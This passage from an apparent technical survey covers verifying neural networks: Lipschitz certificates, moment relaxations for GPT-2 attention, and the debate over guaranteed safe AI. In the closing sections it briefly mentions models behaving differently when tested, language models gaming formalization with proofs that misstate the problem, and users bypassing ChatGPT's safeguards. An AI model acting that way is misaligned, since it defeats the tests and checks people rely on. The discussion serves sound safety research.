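Ataei studies this problem: the largest value of $c^\top y_i$ for one head, when each token can vary in a ball, an ellipsoid or a box. The problem is NP-hard even with constant values and only two tokens in boxes, one of them the query. The proof encodes a graph in $M$ so that the largest possible score gives the maximum cut, which is the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the graph's vertices are split in two. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate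 the largest value to within 1/200 of the output's range when the score varies over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Both results depend on boxes. The problem is easy for two tokens in balls centred at zero with constant values, and Ataei leaves open the case of balls with more keys.

If the query is fixed, the exact maximum is easy to compute. The output can reach a level $\beta$ exactly when some permitted input satisfies

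$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \beta) \ge 0 ,$$

because the weights are the numbers $e^{s_j}$ divided by their sum. With a fixed query, each term depends on a single token, so one can maximize the terms separately and then search for the $\beta$ at which the total is zero. In the two-key example, this gives the true maximum of 0.523. On GPT-2 small, a solution took a median of 0.13 seconds.

The same method handles lists of word substitutions, even when the query can change, by solving one problem for each candidate query. If each of 20 tokens has ten candidates, there are $10^{20}$ possible inputs but only ten problems to solve. The candidates must be the vectors that the head reads, but in later blocks, changing one word also changes the vectors at other positions.

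### The moment relaxation of one head

For a varying query, Ataei uses a moment relaxation whose unknowns are the attention weights $a_j$ and the token changes $u_j$. The moment matrix contains the products $u_iu_j^\top$, which make the scores linear in the matrix entries, and the products $a_ju_j$, which do the same for the output. The relaxation therefore keeps the connection between scores and values that interval bounds lose.

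Softmax is not quadratic. If $\tau$ is the log-sum-exp of the scores and $t_j = s_j - \tau$, then $a_j = e^{t_j}$. The inequality $a_j \ge e^{t_j}$ describes a convex set, which solvers handle through the exponential cone, a standard constraint type alongside positive semidefiniteness. For the reverse inequality, $a_j \le e^{t_j}$, the program replaces the exponential with its chord over the possible range of $t_j$. This adds one exponential cone per key to the semidefinite program.

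Ataei bounds the error of the resulting maximum $r$ against the true maximum $r^\star$:

$$0 \le r - r^\star \le K + \eta H + \tfrac12\sum_j\big(a_j^{\max} - a_j^{\min}\big)\nu_j .$$

The number $K$ measures how much attention the chords can misplace, counting only keys whose values could raise the output. If $t_j$ has a range of width $w$, the chord lies at most $a_j^{\max}w^2/8$ above the exponential. The number $\eta$ bounds the part of a score that comes from multiplying the query's change by a key's change, and $H$ is half the spread of the values. The last sum multiplies each weight's range by $\nu_j$, which is how much that key's value can change. Every term shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, while the output's range shrinks only in proportion to the radius, so the relative error tends to zero as the radius does. Ataei gives a two-key example in which the actual error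 is quadratic in the radius, so no analysis could prove a faster rate for this relaxation.

The constraint $(a_j - a_j^{\min})(a_j^{\max} - a_j) \ge 0$ turned out to be essential. It holds because each weight $a_j$ lies in a known interval, and it is linear in the moment matrix. When Ataei replaced it with the weaker $a_j^2 \le a_j$ in tests on small artificial heads, the error fell roughly in proportion to the radius instead of its square.

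The solver's answer needs the same kind of correction as SDP-FO's, plus an allowance for rounding. In 230 of the 60,154 instances in a preliminary run, the reported optimum was below a value that some permitted input attained, by up to $6.6 \times 10^{-4}$. The corrected bound is valid even though the relaxation has no strictly feasible point.

### Results on GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each block. Ataei tested all of them on five short texts, reading the output at the fifth token. Each normalized token could vary within a ball whose radius was proportional to the token's length. The direction $c$ was that of the head's unperturbed output. The table gives the median excess of each bound as a percentage of the range over which the output can move. The greedy method, also by Ataei, is a fast certificate that bounds attention and values separately.

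| Query | Radius (% of token length) | CROWN | α-CROWN | Greedy | Moment relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 17.2 | 0.4 |
| Fixed | 0.5 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 18.1 | 1.0 |
| Fixed | 1 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 19.3 | 2.2 |
| Fixed | 2 | 25.5 | 19.9 | 21.5 | 4.8 |
| Varying | 0.1 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 20.5 | 0.9 |
| Varying | 0.2 | 18.6 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 1.9 |
| Varying | 0.5 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 23.3 | 4.8 |
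| Varying | 1 | 217 | 172 | 26.9 | 9.8 |

The moment relaxation gave a tighter bound than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 cases, and by at least a factor of two in 96 percent of them. The comparison uses the exact maximum when the query is fixed and the best input found by a local search when it varies, so in the second case the bounds may exceed the true maximum by slightly less than reported. CROWN's error also fell roughly with the square of the radius in these tests, although no theorem guarantees this. The relaxation's advantages are a smaller constant and a proven rate. Running α-CROWN for 500 iterations instead of 20 hardly changed its bounds.

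This accuracy requires about a thousand times CROWN's computing time. On a workstation without a graphics processor, the relaxation took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for CROWN. At 22 seconds per head, certifying all 144 heads for one text, one position and one direction takes about 53 minutes. Longer texts take much more time, with a median of 382 seconds for thirteen tokens and a varying query. A head represents each token with 192 numbers, so the moment matrix grows from 966 rows for five tokens to 2,510 for thirteen.

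The bounds are tight only for very small perturbations, because a GPT-2 score multiplies two long vectors and a small relative change in both can change the score a lot. Ataei found that the largest range of any $t_j$ had a median width of about 240 to 265 times the relative radius. This width reaches 1 when the radius is about 0.4 percent of a token's length, and the corresponding attention weight can then vary by a factor of $e$. At that radius, the chord lies above the exponential by up to 8 percent of the highest possible weight. This maximum error is about 0.6 percent of the highest weight at a radius of 0.1 percent, and about half of the highest weight at a radius of 2 percent.

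In Ataei's measurements, every bound was within 10 percent of the output's range at radii of 0.1 and 0.2 percent. Only 37 percent of the bounds were that close at a radius of 1 percent, where Ataei also included longer stretches of text. On one text at that radius, splitting the score intervals into cases, with 24 solves per head, reduced the median gap between the bound and the best input found from 8.7 to 2.0 percent of the range. But splitting multiplies the computing time and cannot remove the term $\eta H$, which does not depend on the score intervals.

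### From one head to a block

Ataei's certificate covers one head with its normalized inputs. A certificate for the whole model would also have to account for how the perturbation passes through the other heads, the normalizations and the feed-forward layers. Ataei leaves this to future work.

Bound propagation can already pass through whole blocks, but it relaxes each operation separately. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei et al., 2026) improves how it handles products by bounding each one between two planes and adjusting the planes to the property being verified. This verified 85 percent of the instances on which existing methods had failed. Adjusting the planes only moves the error to where it affects that property less. If two factors can vary by $\epsilon_x$ and $\epsilon_y$ around their midpoints, a plane that bounds their product is off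 by at least $\epsilon_x\epsilon_y$ on average.

In GPT-2, the dot product of a query and a key is a sum of 64 such products. If both vectors vary in balls of radius $\rho$ around zero, the sum is at most $\rho^2$, but the planes together allow $64\rho^2$. Ataei proves that every method that bounds operations one at a time adds up separate maxima in this way. For the variance in a normalization with 768 coordinates, the same overestimate is a factor of 767.

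Ataei measured the effect in GPT-2 using the part of a block's response that remains after subtracting its linear approximation. The theory predicted that treating operations separately would overestimate this part by a median factor of 140. At radii of up to 0.1 percent, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times as high as predicted.

A single LMI for a block could treat the operations jointly, as long as the tokens stay in a known region. In the identity for the change in a product, the average $\bar x$ then lies within some $\epsilon$ of a known midpoint $m$, so

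$$\bar x\,\Delta y = m\,\Delta y + e, \qquad e^2 \le \epsilon^2\,\Delta y^2 .$$

In robust control, this is an uncertain gain, which has its own constraint and multiplier. Combining that constraint with those for softmax, normalization and the activations puts a whole block in the form that the S-procedure needs. The result would still include the $\sqrt n$ excess from the softmax constraint. For 20 tokens of GPT-2's width, the changes in the tokens alone would take up 15,360 rows of the matrix, about 16 times as many as the moment matrix has for one head and five tokens.

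## Networks built to satisfy a bound

Certifying a finished network means searching for multipliers with the weights fixed. One can instead fix the bound first and train only over weights that satisfy it. The LipSDP condition of Fazlyab and colleagues is awkward to use this way because it contains the products $\Lambda_kW_k$, and both factors are unknown during training. Treating each product as a single unknown makes the condition convex, but training must then keep the weights inside the permitted set. Wang and Manchester (2023) report in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* that enforcing this constraint becomes a major bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons.

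Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, alternate gradient steps with an SDP during training. The time to solve the SDP grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so they also split the condition into one small SDP per layer, using only the fact that activations never amplify changes in their input. The optimum of each small SDP is the layer's squared spectral norm, so the split gives the product bound again.

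A direct parameterization is a formula that turns any values of its free parameters into weights that satisfy the LMI. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train these parameters without solving an SDP, and the network satisfies the bound after every training step.

### A residual layer with known multipliers

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive such a formula for a residual layer, which adds a correction to its own input:

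$$h(x) = x - 2WT^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x + b), \qquad W^\top W \preceq T .$$

Here $W$ is any matrix, $T$ is diagonal with positive entries, and $\sigma$ is ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid. Let the input change by $\delta$. The inputs to the activations then change by $p = W^\top\delta$ and their outputs by some $q$, so the squared change in the layer's output is

$$\begin{aligned}\|\delta - 2WT^{-1}q\|^2 &= \|\delta\|^2 - 4p^\top T^{-1}q + 4q^\top T^{-1}W^\top WT^{-1}q \\ &\le \|\delta\|^2 - 4\sum_i \frac{q_i(p_i-q_i)}{T_{ii}} \;\le\; \|\delta\|^2 .\end{aligned}$$

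The step to the second line uses the LMI $W^\top W \preceq T$, and the last inequality uses the slope constraint $q_i(p_i-q_i)\ge 0$. This is the S-procedure with multipliers $4/T_{ii}$, which are known in advance from the formula.

A suitable $T$ comes from the Gershgorin theorem, which Syed and Hu use for their ECLipsE-GC formula. For any positive numbers $r_i$, which training can adjust along with $W$, one can take

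$$T_{ii} = \sum_j |W^\top W|_{ij}\,\frac{r_j}{r_i} .$$

With $W = (2,1)$ and all $r_i = 1$, the matrix $W^\top W$ has rows $(4,2)$ and $(2,1)$, so $T$ has entries 6 and 3. The quadratic form of $T - W^\top W$ is $2(u_1-u_2)^2$, which is never negative. The layer is $x - \tfrac23\sigma(2x+b_1) - \tfrac23\sigma(x+b_2)$, and its slope stays between −1 and 1 for any biases.

Araujo and colleagues call these SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) and show that several older designs use the same condition. Setting $T = \|W\|^2I$ gives convex potential layers (CPL). The condition also ensures that the linear map $WT^{-1/2}$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This case covers spectral normalization, which divides a matrix by its largest singular value, and almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), which use the row sums.

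### The sandwich layer

SLL certifies each layer separately, whereas Wang and Manchester parameterize the LipSDP condition for the whole network. They build the LipSDP matrix as a product $PP^\top$, which keeps it positive semidefinite. Choosing $P$ is difficult because the product must also be block-tridiagonal, with diagonal matrices $2\Lambda_k$ in the blocks for the hidden layers.

For a bound of 1, let $P$ have the blocks $\Psi_kA_k$ on its diagonal and $-\Psi_kB_k$ just to their left, where $\Psi_k$ is a positive diagonal matrix and

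$$A_kA_k^\top + B_kB_k^\top = I .$$

The diagonal blocks of $PP^\top$ are then $\Psi_k^2$, so the multipliers are $\Lambda_k = \tfrac12\Psi_k^2$. The neighbouring blocks are $-\Psi_kB_kA_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1}$. Setting these equal to $-\Lambda_kW_k$ gives the weights of hidden layer $k$:

$$W_k = 2\,\Psi_k^{-1}B_kA_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1} .$$

The first layer uses identity matrices for $A_0$ and $\Psi_0$, and the output layer has weights $B_{l+1}A_l^\top\Psi_l$. The Cayley transform produces suitable $A_k$ and $B_k$ from unconstrained matrices, using one matrix inversion per layer. Multiplying both the network's input and its output by $\sqrt L$ changes the bound from 1 to $L$.

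Wang and Manchester prove that this parameterization is complete, meaning that a network satisfies the LipSDP condition exactly when some choice of free parameters produces it. One can also regroup the network into 1-Lipschitz "sandwich layers", each with an activation between two matrices. Since neighbouring weights share parameters, a weight matrix can have a norm above 1 while the network still satisfies a bound of 1.

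Fitting a square wave tests how much of the permitted slope training can use, because the wave's jumps call for the steepest slope allowed. With a bound of 10, the largest slope found was 94.0 percent of the bound for sandwich layers, 67.9 percent for SLL, 64.5 percent for orthogonal layers and 47.9 percent for AOL. With a bound of 1, the sandwich network reached 99.9 percent, although the product of its spectral norms was about 65.9.

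### Systems with memory

Revay, Wang and Manchester had earlier used a similar factorization for recurrent equilibrium networks, which carry a state from one time step to the next and have built-in guarantees of stability and robustness. Wang and Manchester explain that these earlier methods do not scale to large deep networks, and that exploiting the sparsity of the feed-forward condition solves this problem.

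A linear state-space layer with a prescribed gain needs only a short formula. Suppose the layer computes $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ and $y_t = Cx_t + Du_t$, and the matrix with rows $(A, B)$ and $(C, D)$ has no singular value above 1. Then

$$\|x_{t+1}\|^2 + \|y_t\|^2 \le \|x_t\|^2 + \|u_t\|^2 .$$

Adding this up over time from a zero initial state shows that the output never has more energy than the input. Multiplying the output by $\gamma$ gives a gain of at most $\gamma$. The storage function is the squared norm of the state, so the layer's Lyapunov matrix is the identity. Changing the state coordinates gives other Lyapunov matrices.

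### Image classifiers with up to two billion weights

A moderate bound need not reduce accuracy. Wang and Manchester found that, on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks built from every type of layer except AOL classified unperturbed images more accurately than an ordinary convolutional network when the bound was suitable. A bound that was too small lowered accuracy.

They also compared certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. At a Euclidean radius of 36/255, a sandwich network with 26 million weights reached 35.3 percent on CIFAR-100, and an SLL network with 236 million reached 36.5 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, a sandwich network with 39 million weights reached 24.7 percent, and an SLL network with 1.1 billion reached 23.0 percent. The SLL figures predate October 2023, when Araujo and colleagues announced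 that an implementation error had made their original results inaccurate. A later comparison lists 36.7 and 23.2 percent for the same SLL models, which leaves the ranking on each dataset unchanged.

The largest certified networks of this kind do not use an SDP. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a classifier built from orthogonal matrices, shifts of features between neighbouring image positions, and an activation that takes the absolute value of some coordinates. Each of these operations preserves the length of a small change. The product bound of 1 is therefore exact for the part of the network before the final pooling step, so a better certificate could not lower it.

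Training updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, which keeps it orthogonal. Hu and colleagues replace the exponential with a few terms of its series and correct the accumulated error once per epoch. They trained a separate model for each radius on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Weights | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
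|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

In the clean column, training for the larger radius lowers accuracy by about 16 points. Even that radius is small, since a change of length 1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image moves each value by about two thirds of one step on the usual 255-step scale.

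At radius 1, the best earlier Lipschitz model in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2 percent. At 36/255, the two-billion-weight model is only half a point better than the earlier BRONet, which reached 40.7 percent with 86 million weights and additional generated images. In tests on 400 of the classes at radius 1, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 percent, while going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width raised it only from 26.2 to 26.8 percent.

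### Transformers with an enforced bound

Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so a transformer must be modified before any bound can hold. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) removes layer normalization, divides attention scores by the vector dimension $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, and replaces each residual sum with a weighted average of the block's input and output. It also caps the vectors that represent tokens and limits the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

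The bound comes from a layer-by-layer calculation without an SDP. The calculation first bounds how large the activations can become, then combines the Lipschitz bounds of the blocks. It measures distance as the largest root-mean-square change at any token position.

A transformer with about 2 million weights, trained on Shakespeare's text, reached 60 percent accuracy at predicting the next token with a bound below 2. Its validation loss of 1.29 was better than the 1.47 of a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The results for 145 million weights and internet text were very different:

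| Enforced bound | Training tokens | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| $10^{105}$ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% |
| $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| $10^{134}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
| $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (baseline) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

Matching the baseline therefore took a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text.

A bound of $10^{264}$ proves that the model's sensitivity is finite but is useless for certifying predictions. If the top token leads by 10, the guaranteed radius is at most about $10^{-263}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so no two different 32-bit inputs are that close together. The certificate therefore covers only the original input.

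The bound also does not show that the model is extremely sensitive. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline, which suggests that its behaviour on ordinary text is far from the worst case. This measurement does not guarantee similar behaviour on other inputs. Regardless of the bound, the weight limits helped with training, since the modified model trained stably with them and diverged without them.

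### Whether the SDP helps during training

Wang and Manchester's results support the usual view that the product bound is too loose for training and that an SDP-based parameterization gives better networks. Kuang and colleagues argue instead that the product bound is loose mainly when training ignores it, and that penalizing it favors weights for which it is tight. For a deep linear network that must compute the identity, they prove that minimizing the product bound brings it down to the true Lipschitz constant, 1.

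Their training method adds the product bound to the loss and adjusts the size of the penalty until the bound reaches its target. They combine this with a new activation, quadrature, which replaces each neuron's output with the cosine and sine of its input. The squared slopes of these two functions add to 1, so the activation preserves the length of small changes. It also makes separate biases unnecessary, because a shifted sine wave is a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine.

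They compared methods on MNIST using networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer. These are some of the training losses (cross-entropy, lower is better):

| Bound | Sandwich | SLL | CPL | Product bound, ReLU | Product bound, quadrature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | $4.0\times10^{-4}$ | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| 21.5 | $9.9\times10^{-6}$ | $2.6\times10^{-5}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | $8.4\times10^{-5}$ | $9.0\times10^{-6}$ |
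| 46.4 | $8.0\times10^{-7}$ | $6.7\times10^{-6}$ | $3.6\times10^{-6}$ | $9.3\times10^{-7}$ | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ |
| 100 | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ |

Quadrature had the lowest loss at seven of the ten bounds tested, and CPL at the three tightest. The ReLU results are the better test of the product bound because the activation stays the same. With ReLU, the product bound gave about 7.5 times the sandwich network's loss at a bound of 10, and it gave a lower loss only at the three loosest bounds. LipSDP is never looser than the product bound, so the sandwich parameterization already includes every ReLU network of the same shape that meets the target through its product bound. The product bound's lower loss at those three bounds must therefore come from easier optimization.

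The differences in loss hardly affected test accuracy, which was between 98.05 and 98.79 percent for every method and bound. Kuang and colleagues do not report certified accuracy.

Their other experiment trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to $d$ numbers and reconstruct it, with a Lipschitz bound of 1 in a learned norm. They included principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method, for comparison. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel on the training images, in thousandths:

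| Method | $d=8$ | $d=32$ | $d=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.29 |
| Sandwich | 42.01 | 19.10 | 7.77 |
| SLL | 37.87 | 17.25 | 4.27 |
| Product bound, ReLU | 37.87 | 19.09 | 6.02 |
| Product bound, quadrature | 33.37 | 13.28 | 3.38 |

Quadrature's errors were 12 to 24 percent below PCA's across the five sizes tested, while the other networks roughly matched PCA or did worse. The other networks could not have beaten PCA under any Lipschitz bound, because their last hidden layer has $d$ neurons and their output layer is linear. All their reconstructions therefore lie in a flat $d$-dimensional set, and PCA finds the best such set. (SLL's tiny advantage over PCA at $d = 128$ is possible because the experiment computed PCA with an approximate algorithm.) Quadrature avoids this limit by passing $2d$ numbers to its output layer. The experiment thus shows an advantage of the architecture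 but does not show that the product bound is better than an SDP.

Results on larger image classifiers give some support to Kuang and colleagues. Hu and colleagues list certified accuracies at radius 36/255 for networks trained with the same kind of generated images. Networks with 83 million weights reached 76.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 47.6 percent on CIFAR-100 with SLL, and 78.1 and 48.9 percent with Lipschitz regularization, which penalizes the product of the blocks' bounds. The comparison does not include sandwich layers. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small CIFAR-10 networks to about 45 percent accuracy, one with a product bound of 7,618.8 and the other with 15.2. The second network was trained with both weight limits and a different optimizer, so the limits may not account for the whole reduction in the bound.

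### Models trained without the constraint

None of these methods can certify a model already trained without the constraint. The sandwich formula can produce all weights that satisfy the LipSDP condition, but checking whether a given model's weights are among them requires solving LipSDP. Shrinking the weights until they satisfy the condition generally gives a different function, which may need retraining to recover its accuracy. Dividing a trained model's outputs by a known Lipschitz bound $L$ produces a 1-Lipschitz model with the same predictions, but it also divides every margin by $L$, so the certified radii stay the same.

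## The arithmetic of certifying a frontier-scale model

Developers trained today's largest language models without such constraints, so certifying one would mean finding multipliers for its existing weights. Even storing the SDP's matrix can be impossible for a language model, although Zheng and colleagues recall a common view from the 1990s that writing a control problem as an SDP effectively solved it.

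### Memory and computing time

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, uses tokens of width 768 and takes up to 1,024 tokens of text, according to Hugging Face's published configuration. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.configuration_gpt2* sets the hidden layer of each feed-forward part to four times the token width, or 3,072 neurons. Each token therefore passes through $12 \times 3{,}072 = 36{,}864$ hidden neurons.

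A dense matrix with one row per neuron takes 11 gigabytes of memory. One interior-point iteration takes about $3.7\times10^{18}$ operations by the general formula, or six weeks at a trillion operations per second. If one matrix covers all 1,024 tokens, it takes 11 petabytes, and an iteration would take about 130,000 years on a supercomputer that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a much larger model with openly available weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 61 layers, 1.6 trillion parameters, and 385 small feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer. Every token goes through one shared expert and six of the other 384. Each expert has 3,072 neurons, so a token passes through $61 \times 7 \times 3{,}072 = 1{,}311{,}744$ neurons. The table gives the memory for one matrix in double precision, counting only these feed-forward neurons.

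| Matrix | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, full context | 11 PB | $1.4\times10^{25}$ bytes |
| All layers, one token | 11 GB | 14 TB |
| Two adjacent layers, one token | 0.3 GB | 15 GB |
| One layer in a closed-form bound, one token | 0.08 GB | 3.7 GB |

The full context of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a million tokens. The last two rows fit on a single modern graphics processor, and the computing times are also manageable. Each of ECLipsE's small SDPs covers two adjacent layers. For GPT-2, one iteration takes about 18 minutes at a trillion operations per second, so the whole model would take three days at 20 iterations per layer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would similarly take about five weeks on a cluster that sustains $10^{15}$ double-precision operations per second. Even in GPT-2, chordal splitting adds 4.7 million unknowns for each layer that two blocks share, so solving for all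 layers' multipliers at once would be much harder.

At a trillion operations per second, the closed-form bounds take about a second for GPT-2 and less than an hour for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Syed and Hu point out that the largest eigenvalue needed at each layer can come from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and needs no explicit inverse. Power iteration approaches the eigenvalue from below, but in the hidden layers the ECLipsE-Fast multiplier stays valid as long as the estimate exceeds half the true eigenvalue, so only the final eigenvalue needs a guaranteed upper bound.

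### What the count leaves out

The table treats the layers as a chain, but a transformer's skip connections link every layer to every other. The blocks become small again if the running sum of the layers' outputs has its own variables. In GPT-2, a block would then have 4,608 rows, covering the sum before a layer, the layer's neurons and the sum after it.

DeepSeek's experts need a more complicated description than GPT-2's neurons. The parameter count implies three weight matrices per expert, which matches the common gated design, where each hidden value is the product of an activation and a second linear function. As in attention, a quadratic constraint can limit the change in such a product only if its factors are bounded. The extra terms require about three rows per neuron instead of one, so the matrices take about nine times as much memory, which still fits on a small cluster.

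Selecting experts causes a different problem, because the model ranks the experts for each token and a tiny change in the input can swap the sixth-ranked expert for the seventh. The output then jumps, so the model has no finite Lipschitz constant across the swap. A certificate can cover only a region in which the selection stays constant, and it must include a proof that the selection is constant there.

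The count omits attention across tokens. One certificate for the feed-forward layers covers every position, but a certificate for attention must include all the tokens in one matrix. Ataei's moment relaxation for a single GPT-2 head adds 193 rows to that matrix per token. At 1,024 tokens, the matrix would have about 198,000 rows and take up 312 gigabytes, and it would cover only one head, one position and one output direction. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 7,808 query heads and a context about a thousand times as long. Recent models also select which earlier entries to read. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that selects 512 entries for its sparse attention, and this selection creates another place where the output can jump.

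The model's own arithmetic is also far from exact. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that a smaller model in the same family uses 4-bit numbers for its experts and 8-bit numbers elsewhere. Storing the weights this way is harmless because the certificate can use the stored values, but rounding during the computation is more serious. Rounding to an 8-bit format with three fraction bits can change a value by about 6 percent, and Murray's test for rounding errors certified no images even in 16-bit arithmetic.

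### How looseness compounds

Even a bound that fits in memory may be useless. If a method bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results, any excess multiplies too. Over 100 layers, overestimating each one by a factor of 1.1 or 2 gives

$$1.1^{100} \approx 1.4\times10^4, \qquad 2^{100} \approx 1.3\times10^{30} .$$

Suppose the true Lipschitz constant is 1 and the top token leads by 10. The true guaranteed radius is then 10, but the certified radius would be about 0.0007 in the first case and $8\times10^{-30}$ in the second. To keep the total excess below a factor of 10, the average excess per layer would have to stay below 2.3 percent.

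Measurements on small trained networks are worse than that. On the eight-layer MNIST network tested by Wang and colleagues, the product bound exceeded the largest sampled slope by an average factor of 4.1 per layer. The SDP over the whole network reduced this to 1.28. For the 18-layer MaxMin network tested by Pauli and colleagues, the best SDP bound corresponds to a factor of 1.24 per layer, which would compound to about 2 billion over 100 layers. Sampling can miss the steepest slope, so the true factors may be smaller, and nobody knows whether they would stay the same in deeper networks.

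A network designed to limit this compounding, such as LipNeXt, can avoid most of it. But the larger transformer that Newhouse and colleagues trained with weight limits matched its baseline's performance only with a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$.

### What a quadratic certificate can express

Even a tight Lipschitz bound for a whole language model would show only how much the output can change, not whether it is harmless. A model that answers every prompt with the same instructions for making a poison has a Lipschitz constant of zero. A safe model also sometimes has to be sensitive to small changes in a prompt, because adding the word "not" to a request can reverse the right response.

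Because the S-procedure works only with quadratic expressions, the conditions and the conclusion of a certificate must both concern measurable quantities.

| Claim | Can a quadratic certificate express it? |
|---|---|
| Disturbances die out, or their energy grows by at most a factor $\gamma$ | Yes |
| A machine's state stays inside a given ellipsoid | Yes |
| The top token keeps the highest score for all inputs within a given distance | Yes, with one inequality per rival token |
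| A linear detector's reading stays below a threshold | Yes, but the detector may be wrong |
| An answer is true | No |
| A text will not help anyone build a weapon | No |

The third claim requires 50,256 inequalities for GPT-2's vocabulary. One could use it to prove that a model keeps choosing the first word of a refusal when the vectors representing a dangerous request change slightly. But the vectors for a paraphrase can be far from those for the original request. The proof also covers only one generated token, and each new token changes the input to the next step abruptly.

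Other formal methods have similar limits. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the software boundary around an unverified model. This method can restrict the actions and arguments that cross the boundary, but it does not cover truthfulness or non-manipulation, because checking them requires interpreting what the output means.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers argue that advanced AI will need formal guarantees despite these difficulties. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the system satisfies the specification within that model. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of harm,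 or an estimate that converges to a valid bound with more computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can't rule out failures that nobody has found. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognize a test and behave differently during it, and later use can create situations that no test included. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory.

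In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools. This still holds for an ordinary large transformer, but it is too broad as a general claim. Verifiers have proved narrow properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, and LipNeXt certifies predictions of a network with two billion, although these results depend on tiny perturbations or a special architecture. Hatfield-Dodds also says that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. That depends on the case, since rounding hardly mattered in Murray's tests on ordinarily trained image classifiers but could matter much more in 8-bit arithmetic.

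Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that it matches reality. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, develops this objection with the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20 percent of a Mars mission's failure risk, and the proof did not cover the rest. He argues that a precise model for an AI system that interacts with people would have to include human bodies and minds.

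*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the world model only has to be sound, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen, and need not be precise. A model that bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the temperature. Robust control uses the same idea when it replaces a component with a quadratic constraint. Proving that the constraint holds is the difficult part, and it is much harder for a person than for a valve.

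The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. The reply concedes that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. It recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and other fields with good scientific models. The two sides still disagree about how many important problems fall in such fields, and whether solving them would reduce the most serious risks from AI. Hatfield-Dodds, for example, supports using AI to write verified software but expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, leaving risks that such software does not address.

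Writing the specification is another source of error. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two language models on 303 logic problems and found that they can produce valid proofs of statements that misrepresent the original problem. A proof checker cannot detect this because it has no access to the intended meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, similarly finds that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are usually syntactically correct but often wrong in meaning.

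### How ARIA's programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme, described in its *Safeguarded AI*, that originally aimed to show how frontier AI could work under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialized AI to do this. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

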